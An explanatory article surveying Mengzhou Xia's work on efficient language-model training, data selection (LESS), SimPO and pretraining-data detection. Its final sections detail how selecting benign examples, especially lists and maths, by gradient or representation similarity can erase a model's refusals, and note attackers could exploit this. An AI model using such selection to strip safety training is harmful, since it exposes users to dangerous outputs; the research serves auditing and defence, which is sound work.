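# Mengzhou Xia's research on how training data shapes language models and their safety

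## Who is Mengzhou Xia, and what does her research try to achieve?

Mengzhou Xia is a computer scientist who works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She studies how to train capable models on a small budget, which training examples give a model a particular ability, and why some harmless-looking examples make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. She received her doctorate from Princeton University in 2025 with a thesis called *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*.

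Xia studied at Fudan University in China and then at Carnegie Mellon University, where she worked with Graham Neubig and published mainly on machine translation. At Princeton, her adviser was Danqi Chen. She interned at Meta AI, Microsoft Research and Bloomberg AI, and received fellowships from Bloomberg and Apple, according to MIT's *Mengzhou Xia* (2024), a profile for a programme that promotes young researchers. Her final oral examination was on 19 November 2025. Princeton University's notice, *Mengzhou Xia FPO* (2025), lists Chen, Sanjeev Arora and Peter Henderson as examiners, all of whom have co-authored work with her. Chen's *Lab* lists her as now at OpenAI and an incoming assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon.

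### How a language model learns

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, software measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual text, an error called the loss. It then computes the gradient for each example, which gives the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest and how steep that rise would be. The weights move a small step in a direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with more examples. Since each example has its own gradient, researchers can compare examples by comparing their gradients. If two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one example will tend to lower it on the other.

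In pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive phase, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers, which teaches the model to follow requests. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones. "Post-training" covers everything after pre-training.

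Researchers disagree about how much the later phases of training can add. The speaker in *Rethinking Pretraining*, a 2026 MLSys conference talk, argues that nearly all advanced abilities come from the pre-training data, while later training controls how the model behaves. If that is right, a small set of fine-tuning examples can have a large effect because it draws on abilities the model already has. That effect could be good or bad, and much of Xia's work on data depends on this possibility.

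### More performance from the same compute

Xia's research starts from the cost of training language models. In *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*, a spring 2025 guest lecture with the same title as her thesis, she used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as an example. The model has 8 billion weights, which is small by industry standards. Pre-training it took 1.5 million hours of H100 chip time and cost more than $3 million; the same job would occupy Princeton's cluster for about four months. In her thesis abstract, she adds that the leading models are proprietary, which makes them hard for outsiders to adapt.

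In the lecture, she plots performance against compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, as a curve. The "Pareto frontier" of the title is the best performance achievable at each level of compute. She calls a technique a "compute multiplier" if it raises the curve, so that the same compute produces a better model. She splits compute into model size, data and training objective (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower) and offers a multiplier for each. Sheared LLaMA (2023) reduces model size by cutting whole parts out of an existing model and training what remains. LESS (2024) selects data, using gradients to pick the examples most useful for a chosen task. SimPO (2024) is her multiplier for the training objective.

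The split is useful but approximate. Model size and the amount of data determine how much compute a training run needs, while the objective mostly affects how good the resulting model is. The word "multiplier" is literal only for compression, which Xia says takes about 3% of the compute needed to pre-train a model of that size from scratch. For data selection, she compares scores at a fixed amount of data, and for the objective, at a fixed model and dataset. She doesn't estimate how much extra compute standard training would need to match those scores. Data selection and the new objective are also post-training techniques, and post-training takes far less compute than pre-training, so their main benefit is a better model.

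Chen shares much of this research programme. In the abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk, *Training Language Models in Academia*, she names almost the same areas as places where university researchers can contribute: small but capable models, training data, and post-training methods for models whose weights are public. Xia's profile also mentions working within "an academic budget".

### SimPO and the training objective

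SimPO addresses a late stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), gives each answer a score and pushes the better answer's score above the other's. The score depends on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, pointed out that the frozen copy plays no part when the model later writes text. What guides generation is, roughly, the model's own average log-probability per token, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose the better of two equally long answers starts at an average of −2.0 and the worse one at −1.0, and training moves them to −1.6 and −1.2. The better answer has gained and the worse one has lost, so DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked, yet the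 model is still more likely to write the worse answer. Meng and her co-authors' test found this in almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ranked correctly. Their fix was to make the average itself the score:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, |*y*| its length in tokens, π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) the probability the model assigns to the answer, and β a scaling constant. Training pushes the better answer's score above the other's by a set margin. The frozen copy is no longer necessary, and removing it cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO set-up. In the lecture, Xia showed gains over DPO of 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult technical queries. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer on the test against one from an older GPT-4.

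These results are from 2024, on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the gains varied widely. The largest, from 15.9% to 23.4%, came on a version of Llama 3 that the team had instruction-tuned. On Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which was a much stronger starting point, the win rate rose only from 32.6% to 33.8%. The team tuned the settings of every competing method separately, which reduces the risk that DPO was artificially weak. It also tested SimPO with parts removed. Without the division by length, one Mistral model's win rate fell from 16.6% to 9.4%, slightly worse than DPO, and its answers became long and repetitive.

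SimPO improved chat but lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 dropped from 68.7% to 50.7%. DPO did about as badly, at 49.8%, but on the team's own version of Llama 3, SimPO lowered the score about twice as much as DPO did. Meng and colleagues state that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty, and that their preference data deals mainly with helpfulness. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, did rise, which is encouraging but is little evidence of whether the models refuse harmful requests.

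It is harder to tell how much of SimPO's best-known success is due to its training objective. The team applied it to Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the result ranked first among models under 10 billion weights on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers. In *Small Language Models*, a Princeton lecture in autumn 2024, Xia said the training took 16 GPU hours and asked where the gain came from. Google had not released the details of Gemma's earlier training, and a separate model had chosen the preferred answers in the new data. The SimPO paper reports that switching to this stronger judge improved results considerably, so part of the gain came from the data.

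Other researchers quickly adopted the method. *MDPO* (2025) calls it one of the most popular preference methods. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training without a frozen copy lets the model drift more easily and can be less stable than DPO.

### Where safety and transparency enter

As a fourth-year doctoral student, Xia gave her interests as efficient training, the use of structure in text, and the effects of model scale. She did not list safety, although she had already co-authored papers on racial bias in hate-speech detection and on gender bias. On her later homepage, she describes a line of work on how data affects a model's capabilities, safety and transparency, with one paper for each: LESS, the benign-data paper of 2024, and a method for detecting pre-training data. Her thesis abstract uses the same three words.

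The first two share a tool, LESS. In her lecture, she presents the benign-data paper as an application of LESS, because comparing gradients can identify harmless-looking examples that damage safety training as well as examples that teach a skill. Safety therefore entered her research largely through a question about data, and it has no compute multiplier of its own.

Transparency is a somewhat different aim from the others in her research. LESS and the benign-data paper study how training examples affect a model, while the detection work tries to establish which texts a model was trained on when its developer will not say. This matters for copyright, privacy and testing, since a model that has been trained on the test questions will score too well.

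Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a simple detector called Min-K% Prob. It rests on the hypothesis that an unfamiliar text will usually contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability, whereas a text from the training data will contain fewer. The method looks up the log-probability of every token in a passage, keeps the lowest *k* per cent and averages them:

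$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i\in \text{lowest }k\%}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

*E* is the number of tokens kept. With *k* at 20, the team's chosen value, the method scores a 200-token passage by its 40 least probable tokens. A high average suggests that the model saw the passage in training. The method needs only the token probabilities, whereas earlier detectors often needed a second model trained on similar data, which is impractical when only the company knows what the data was.

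To test Min-K% Prob, the team collected 394 Wikipedia articles about events after the start of 2023, which could not have been in the models' training data, and 394 older ones that probably were. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method. Detection was easier with larger models and longer passages. The team then used the method to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. After calibrating it on books known to be in or out of the training data, they ran it on excerpts from 100 others. In nearly 90% of those books, it flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data.

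Later figures are much less favourable. In a comparison across five model sizes, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives Min-K% scores of 50.1 to 57.5 on Wikipedia text, where 50 is chance, and no higher than 55 on general web pages or medical papers. Min-K% did well only on computer code, scoring 73.6 to 83.0. The gap is probably due to the original test, in which the seen and unseen articles came from different dates, so a detector could score above chance because recent events contain unfamiliar names and phrases. The calibration for the book study has a similar weakness, as its unseen books were all first published in 2023. The claim about GPT-3 is therefore less secure than the original numbers suggest. The method is still a standard point of comparison, and *Gap-K%* (2026) counts it among the state of the art.

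### Whose work it is

Every paper Xia lists in *Publications* up to 2024 has at least three authors. She is the sole first author of Sheared LLaMA. She shares first authorship with Sadhika Malladi on LESS, with Luxi He on the benign-data paper, and with Yu Meng on SimPO. Weijia Shi and Anirudh Ajith lead the detection paper, on which Xia is third of eight authors. Xia presents the work as three compute multipliers in her own lecture, but several of the papers she groups this way could equally be seen as part of someone else's agenda.

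## How can a language model be trained with less compute and less data?

When Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023, the smallest had 7 billion weights. Xia explains in her lecture that anyone who wanted a strong model with 3 billion weights had to pre-train one from scratch. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) instead cut Llama 2 7B down to models with 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion weights, then continued pre-training them.

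### Cutting a large model down to size

Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model. Removing individual weights instead can shrink a model further but does little to speed it up. Xia and colleagues fixed the shape of each small model in advance, copying existing designs because they assumed the designers had already balanced quality against speed. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads (units that draw information from earlier words), and it represents each token by 4,096 numbers. The 1.3B model has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 2,048 numbers per token, the same as the open model Pythia-1.4B.

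The hard part is deciding which layers and heads to keep. The software attaches a mask to each removable part, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part's output. A part with a mask of 0 contributes nothing, and a part with a mask of 1 works as before. Training adjusts the masks and the weights together, and the masks follow a probability distribution that pushes most of them to 0 or 1. There is also a penalty for ending up with the wrong number of parts. For the heads in one layer, it is

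$$\lambda\Big(\sum z-H\Big)+\phi\Big(\sum z-H\Big)^2$$

Here *z* stands for the masks, *H* is the target number of heads, and λ and φ are multipliers that training adjusts to increase the penalty for a wrong count. If the target is 16 and the masks add up to 20, the penalty is 4λ + 16φ; if they add up to 16, it is zero. The objective also includes the model's ordinary prediction loss, so the procedure searches for the sub-network of the required shape that predicts text best.

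Pruning to a fixed shape initially makes the model worse at predicting text. An earlier method of Xia's, which let the number of heads vary from layer to layer, produced a 1.3B model with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 9.1 straight after pruning, compared with 10.3 for the fixed shape. But the fixed-shape model generated text faster, at 58 tokens a second compared with 51, and about half a billion extra tokens of training closed the gap in quality.

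Pruning runs about five times slower than ordinary training, so the team used only 0.4 billion tokens for it and 50 billion for continued pre-training. The training text came from seven sources, and the pruned model recovered at different rates on each. Its error fell quickly on code from GitHub but more slowly on C4, a large collection of web pages. To correct this, the team used a method called dynamic batch loading. It sets a target for each source, which is the estimated error of a Llama 2 model of the same size if Meta had trained one from scratch. At regular intervals, the software measures how far the model's error is above each target, multiplies that source's share of the data by the exponential of the gap, and rescales the shares to add up to one. A source whose error is 0.1 above its target gains about 10% in share relative to one that has reached its target. For the 1.3B model,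 C4's share rose from 15% to 49.2%.

GitHub supplied only 0.8% of the 2.7B model's data, down from 4.5% in the original mix, and the model was weak at programming. It solved 4.9% of the problems in a standard test on the first attempt, while OpenLLaMA 3B v2, an open model of similar size, solved 10.4%. The 2.7B model did better on the eleven language tasks that the team used as its main test, averaging 56.7 to OpenLLaMA v2's 55.7. The 1.3B model averaged 51.0 on the same tasks, and its closest rival, TinyLlama 1.1B, averaged 50.0. Both small models were good for their size but well short of the original Llama 2 7B, which scored 64.6.

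The claimed 32-fold saving is in the compute needed to match OpenLLaMA v2, a model trained on a trillion tokens. It leaves out the compute Meta had already used to train Llama 2 7B on two trillion. Xia and colleagues respond that TinyLlama was trained on three trillion tokens, more than Llama 2 and the pruning combined, and is still slightly weaker than their pruned model. They take this as strong evidence that pruning may be inherently more efficient. But that comparison counts tokens, and each token takes more compute to process in a larger model. By the usual estimate, in which compute is proportional to weights times tokens, Llama 2 7B took about four times as much compute as TinyLlama. Pruning therefore saves compute for someone who can download the larger model for free, but not when the compute used to train that model is included.

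A fairer comparison is between pruning a large model and continuing to train a small one. The team tested this by continuing to train INCITE-Base-3B, another open model. INCITE started ahead but levelled off, and the pruned model overtook it, although the team concedes that its training schedule for INCITE may not have been the best. The team also notes that a small model nearly as good as the large one may be the better starting point. The case for pruning was therefore strongest when good small models were scarce, as they were in 2023. The method also needs open training data that covers whatever the small model should be good at, and the main experiments used only one size of source model.

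### Choosing examples by their gradients

For fine-tuning, developers have large mixed collections of instructions and answers, much of which may be irrelevant to the task they care about. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked how to pick the most useful examples from such collections, given only a handful of examples of the target task.

Their method estimates how much one training step on a candidate example *z* would lower the model's loss on a target example *z′*. Write θ<sub>t</sub> for the weights before the step and θ<sub>t+1</sub> for the weights after it. If the step is small, the loss changes approximately in a straight line:

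$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})\approx \ell(z';\theta_t)+\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The angle brackets are a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. In the simplest form of training, the step is the candidate's gradient multiplied by a small step size η and reversed in sign. Substituting this gives

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\rangle$$

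The larger the dot product of the two gradients, the more the step should help. Garima Pruthi and colleagues used this formula in 2020 to find mislabelled training data. Applying it to instruction tuning required several changes.

Developers usually fine-tune language models with an optimizer called Adam, which updates each weight by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. LESS therefore compares the target's gradient with the update that Adam would make on the candidate. In a test with an unusually long warm-up, this scored an average of 50.5 over three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 when using the candidate's plain gradient. Random selection scored 46.0, so most of the benefit came from using gradients at all.

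The gradients also depend on the state of the model, which depends on the training data the developer is trying to choose. LESS gets around this with a warm-up, in which the model trains on a random 5% of the pool for four passes. A saved copy from each pass supplies the gradients, and the warm-up also supplies Adam's running averages. When the gradients came from the untuned Llama 2 7B instead, training on the selected data gave an average score of 46.2, practically the same as random selection, compared with 49.3 after the standard warm-up.

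A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, which is far too many to store for every example. LESS shrinks it in two steps. It first uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This leaves 135 million trainable numbers in Llama 2 7B, or about 2% of the total. LESS then multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random plus and minus ones, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers. Such random projections approximately preserve dot products, so LESS can compare the compressed gradients.

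The last change is to score candidates by cosine similarity instead of the dot product, which favors longer updates. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and two candidates have updates of (0.6, 0.8) and (10, 0). The dot products are 5 and 30, so the second candidate scores higher, but only because its update is ten times as long. The first candidate's update points in exactly the same direction as the target's gradient. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the gradient and the update, which leaves only the direction. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the first candidate now scores higher.

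Taken literally, the derivation favours the dot product, since a longer step in a partly useful direction could lower the loss more. But an example's gradient is the average over all the tokens in its answer, and these averages tend to be smaller for longer answers, so ranking by dot product selects mostly short ones. When the team tried it, the chosen answers averaged between 11 and 20 tokens, compared with 105 in a random sample, and on two of three benchmarks the resulting model did worse than one trained on randomly selected data. Cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, reduced this bias. For a set of reasoning tasks, it raised the average answer length from 19 tokens to 101.

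Adding up the four saved copies, each weighted by its average step size, gives the final score:

$$\text{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

If the target task has several subtasks, LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask, assigns each candidate training example its highest score on any subtask, and keeps the top 5% of candidates.

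### What the selected data achieved

The pool held about 270,000 examples from four public collections. The team fine-tuned three models and tested them on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about a passage, in several languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). The number of target examples ranged from 9 for TyDiQA to 285 for MMLU.

| Model | Benchmark | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS lead over random |
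|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 3.4 |
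| Mistral 7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 1.5 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases. Xia and colleagues say in the text that it led by 2 to 5 points, but in their table the lead ranges from 0.6 to 3.7 points and is below 2 in four cases. Leads above 4 points appear only where one model chose the data for another.

The 5% chosen by LESS also beat the full pool in five of the nine cases, including all three with Mistral. The team suggests that the full pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful to a given task. But fine-tuning didn't always help, even when LESS's selection beat the full pool. Without any fine-tuning, Mistral scored 62.4 on MMLU and Llama 2 13B scored 55.3, both higher than after training on LESS's selection. A small selection also isn't always enough. On GSM8K, training on LESS's selection gave a score of 21.0, compared with 17.0 for random data and 30.5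 for the full pool, which contains many similar problems.

For a Bengali question about a passage, LESS selected an English example that also required answering a question from a passage, while two simpler methods selected Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, including hate-speech classification. This is one hand-picked case, but it fits the idea that gradients reflect the skill an example trains more than the words it contains.

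Data selected with one model can also work for another. Data that Llama 2 7B selected beat random data in all six tests on Llama 2 13B and Mistral, and in three it also beat data the trained model had selected for itself. A small model could therefore save compute by selecting data for a much larger one. But when models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 1 billion weights, selected TyDiQA data for Llama 2 7B, the scores were 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data. The team concluded that transfer can be unpredictable, particularly between models of very different ability.

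### Whether the selection is worth its cost

Computing the gradients for the whole pool took 48 hours on one A100 chip. Ranking the data then takes less than a minute, and the stored gradients can be reused for any number of target tasks. For a single task, though, 48 hours is a lot of computing for a method meant to reduce it.

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) count the compute used to select data as well as the compute used for training. Calculating an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it once, so if the selecting model is as large as the one being trained, scoring the pool takes at least as much compute as training on all of it once. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. For a fixed amount of training data, LESS was consistently the best method. Once they counted the compute for selection, it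 did worse at 7 and 13 billion weights than methods that need much less compute, such as matching words or comparing texts with a small embedding model (which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning). LESS was worth its extra compute when a 7B model selected data for a 70B one, and Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model needs to be about ten times as large as the selector. LESS can also come out ahead when the compute for selection is spread over many tasks, but with a 7B selector this took 20 tasks.

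Even if compute is ignored, LESS now has a strong competitor in RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples and needs no gradients. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks. RDS+ averaged 46.4, LESS 44.2, and two kinds of random selection 40.9 and 42.2. LESS was the best method on TyDiQA but the worst on a coding test, where it scored 19.6 and random selection scored at least 27.0. In the original LESS experiments, a simpler method similar to RDS+ had done worse than random selection. That method used only the last token of each example, while RDS+ takes a weighted average over all of them, so part of LESS's early advantage probably came from being compared with a weak alternative.

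The difference grows with the size of the pool. Running LESS on the full collection of 5.8 million examples would have taken more compute than Ivison and colleagues could spare, but RDS+'s score rose to 50.5 there. Several other methods got worse with a larger pool, and when the team selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks at once, most of the methods tested did worse than random selection. Open instruction-tuned models often use hundreds of thousands of examples or more, so results from a small pool may be a poor guide to how these methods perform in practice.

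Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give the most useful explanation of these mixed results, because they tested separately how a method represents examples and how it picks among them. To test the representations, they sorted a pool of examples into ten groups by similarity to the target task and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS's gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily as the groups became less similar. With RDS+ or an embedding model, similarity had little relation to the loss, and the least similar group occasionally gave the lowest loss. This is good evidence for the derivation behind LESS, which predicts a lower loss.

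However, a lower loss does not always mean better task performance. In the most similar group, the examples chosen by the embedding model led to better performance than those chosen by LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Xia and colleagues had listed this mismatch between loss and performance as a limitation, along with the assumption that the benefits of examples add up. Two identical examples get the same high score, although the second probably teaches the model little.

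The rule for picking examples was a weaker part of LESS. Taking the candidates with the highest score on any target example did consistently worse than other rules. Nayak and colleagues suggest this may be because the selected examples cluster around a few of the targets. Taking the closest match to each target example in turn worked better for small selections. With that rule, LESS's gradients gave the best results on three of five tasks, but the advantage over random selection shrank as the selection grew from 500 to 10,000 examples. With a newer pool of instruction data, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS on task performance. LESS is therefore most attractive for small selections, and a developer would still need to compare it with random data from the same pool.

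The compute needed to select data may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Nayak and colleagues found that models with only 135 million weights can select data for much larger ones. *LESSER* (2026) keeps the selecting model but computes gradients only for its output layer, the last step before it predicts a token. In a test of how well each method avoids corrupted problems, 29.7% of the examples LESSER chose were corrupted, compared with 27.3% for full gradients. LESSER also works for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. With its selections, a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model reached the final accuracy of random selection in 70% fewer training steps.

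## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's safety?

Developers often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects the refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two collections of ordinary instructions, Alpaca (with answers written by an OpenAI model) and Dolly (with answers written by people). They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. For Llama, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly.

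Openly harmful data did far more damage, with a hundred examples raising the harmfulness rate to 80.0% for Llama and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers can try to screen out harmful examples, but nothing in Alpaca or Dolly obviously needs removing. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful works against training it to refuse. Either could be true of fine-tuning in general, so neither explains why some benign data should do more damage than the rest. The team also warned that an attacker might seek out the most damaging benign data.

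### Two ways to rank a dataset

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which benign examples weaken a model's safety most. They used keywords to remove harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the rest by similarity to a few known harmful examples, in which the answer complies with a harmful request. A developer could use such a ranking to audit a dataset before training, since a filter for harmful content would not remove any of these examples.

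The first ranking compares representations, the long lists of numbers into which a model converts text. It takes the list at the last token of each answer and finds the benign examples whose lists point in nearly the same direction as those of the harmful examples. This takes little compute because it only requires running the model. But two examples with similar representations can still change the model's weights in different ways.

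The second ranking compares gradients, using a simplified form of LESS with the harmful examples as the target. Unlike LESS, it calculates gradients only at the start of training and uses only the first few tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

With harmful examples as the only reference, the gradient ranking failed. The 100 Alpaca examples closest to the harmful ones produced a harmful-response rate of 46.6%, but the 100 furthest away, supposedly the safest, produced 53.1%. On Dolly the result was worse still, at 4.9% for the closest and 47.9% for the furthest. He and colleagues therefore added a second reference, made up of safe answers to the same harmful requests:

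$$\text{score}(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

Here *g*(*z*) is the benign example's gradient, scaled to a standard length, and the other two terms are the average gradients of the harmful and safe references. He and colleagues say only that other factors probably confuse the results of comparing examples with the harmful reference alone, but the right-hand form suggests why adding the safe one helps. Both references contain the same requests, so subtracting one average gradient from the other cancels what they share and leaves mostly the difference between complying and refusing. Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.3 to both references, and another has 0.1 to the harmful one and −0.1 to the safe one. Using the harmful reference alone would rank the first as more dangerous, but using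 both gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.2.

With this change, the top 100 Alpaca examples produced a rate of 66.5% and the bottom 100 only 3.8%. For Dolly, the top 100 produced 53.3% and the bottom 100 produced 17.5%. Randomly chosen Dolly examples produced 8.2%, less than the bottom 100, so a low score did not guarantee safety. The choice of reference examples also matters. When the harmful examples came from hate speech instead of illegal activities, the rate for the top 100 Alpaca examples fell to 40.2%.

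### What 100 examples did

For the main test, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and sent each resulting model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is again the share of answers that received the worst rating. The table gives the average over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
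|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Top 100 by representation | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Top 100 by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Full dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The original model's rate was 0%. On Alpaca, both rankings beat random selection by far more than the variation between runs. The Dolly results are less clear. The examples chosen by representation did less damage than the full dataset, and those chosen by gradient did only 8.5 points more, with a standard deviation of 17.4. The representation ranking also failed on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, where its bottom 100 examples did more damage than its top 100.

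He and colleagues report that the Alpaca examples ranked highest by representation did more damage than 100 openly harmful ones, which produced a rate of 65.8%. This comparison depends on how answers are scored. Their judge marked down vague and repetitive answers. When the team instead counted every answer without a refusal phrase, the rates were 94.6% for the benign examples and 95.3% for the harmful ones. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that counting phrases misses some refusals by fine-tuned models, and that how many it misses depends on the model's style. It is safer to conclude that the two sets did about equal damage.

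The team also trained other models on the Alpaca examples selected using Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2 13B, the representation set produced 71.8%, compared with 28.8% for random data. The gap was smaller on Llama 3 8B (57.0% and 25.9%) and smaller again on Google's Gemma 7B (49.3% and 34.2%). The gradient set produced 43.3% on Llama 3 and 48.8% on Gemma. Gemma's different training settings may account for some of the drop, but the selection also seems to depend partly on the model used to make it.

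In her lecture, Xia shows a chart in which LESS leads random selection by 58 and 45 points. The 58 matches the representation ranking's lead on Alpaca (71.0 minus 13.0), but that ranking uses no gradients and so is not a form of LESS. The gradient ranking's lead on Alpaca was 53.5 points. The 45 matches the gradient ranking's lead on Dolly. The chart therefore seems to show the better ranking for each dataset under a single label. The difference on Alpaca is small, but the chart attributes to LESS a result from a method that needs much less computation.

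### Lists, mathematics and the first words of an answer

When He and colleagues read the selected examples, they found many lists and mathematics questions. All of the top Alpaca examples ranked by representation were lists. Of the top 100 ranked by gradient, 45 asked for a list. With hate speech as the harmful reference, 32 of the top 100 by gradient were mathematics or unit conversions.

To check whether the format mattered, the team drew random lists and mathematics questions from Alpaca. Training on a hundred lists produced a harmful-response rate of 39.4%, and training on a hundred mathematics questions produced 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. When the team rewrote the answers in those random examples as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, with standard deviations of 8.6 and 5.4. The questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same, so the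 change in format accounts for the increase, though the experiment covers only one dataset and one model.

Oddly, the rewritten answers did more damage than real lists. One possible reason is that someone had asked for the real lists, so the model could learn to write a list when asked. The rewritten answers may have taught it to start a list whatever the question.

That would fit one of the paper's two conjectures, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that starts with an apology will usually refuse, while one that starts with a list item will usually continue the list. Fine-tuning on lists could therefore remove refusals without teaching the model anything harmful. In the lecture, Xia states as a finding that such answers bring out harmful content through their "affirmative, concrete response styles", but the paper offers this only as a possibility.

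The other conjecture is that lists and mathematics push the weights in the same direction as harmful data. The measured cosine similarities are very small, at 0.05 for lists (an angle of about 87 degrees) and 0.01 for GSM8K. Random examples averaged −0.04 and varied by only 0.003 between samples, so the differences are probably real. But the similarities predict the damage poorly. A random hundred GSM8K problems produced a rate of 41.0%, slightly more than the lists, although their similarity was only a fifth as large. Random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from the harmful data and still raised the rate from 0% to 13.0%.

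### Is similarity to harmful data the cause?

Other researchers have since found damaging benign examples without using a harmful reference. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for examples that were unusual for the model. They also repeated He and colleagues' method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a different set of harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. On Alpaca, the average harm rating, from 1 to 5, was 1.13 after fine-tuning on random examples, 3.52 with He and colleagues' selection and 3.47 with Guan, Hu and colleagues' selection. On Dolly, the three ratings were 1.21, 3.40 and 3.71. The replication is good independent support for the original result on Llama 2, and the new method's results mean that similarity to harmful data is only one way to find examples that damage safety.

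In an early version of Guan and colleagues' method, more than 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. The team then chose examples by length alone and found that answers of fewer than four tokens did a great deal of damage to safety. They explain this by the same idea about first words, since a very short answer contains little else. The resulting models also gave very short answers, which limited the practical help they could offer. The team notes that few people would fine-tune a model on only 100 examples. When they continued training on ordinary data, the damage from He and colleagues' selection faded faster than the damage from their own.

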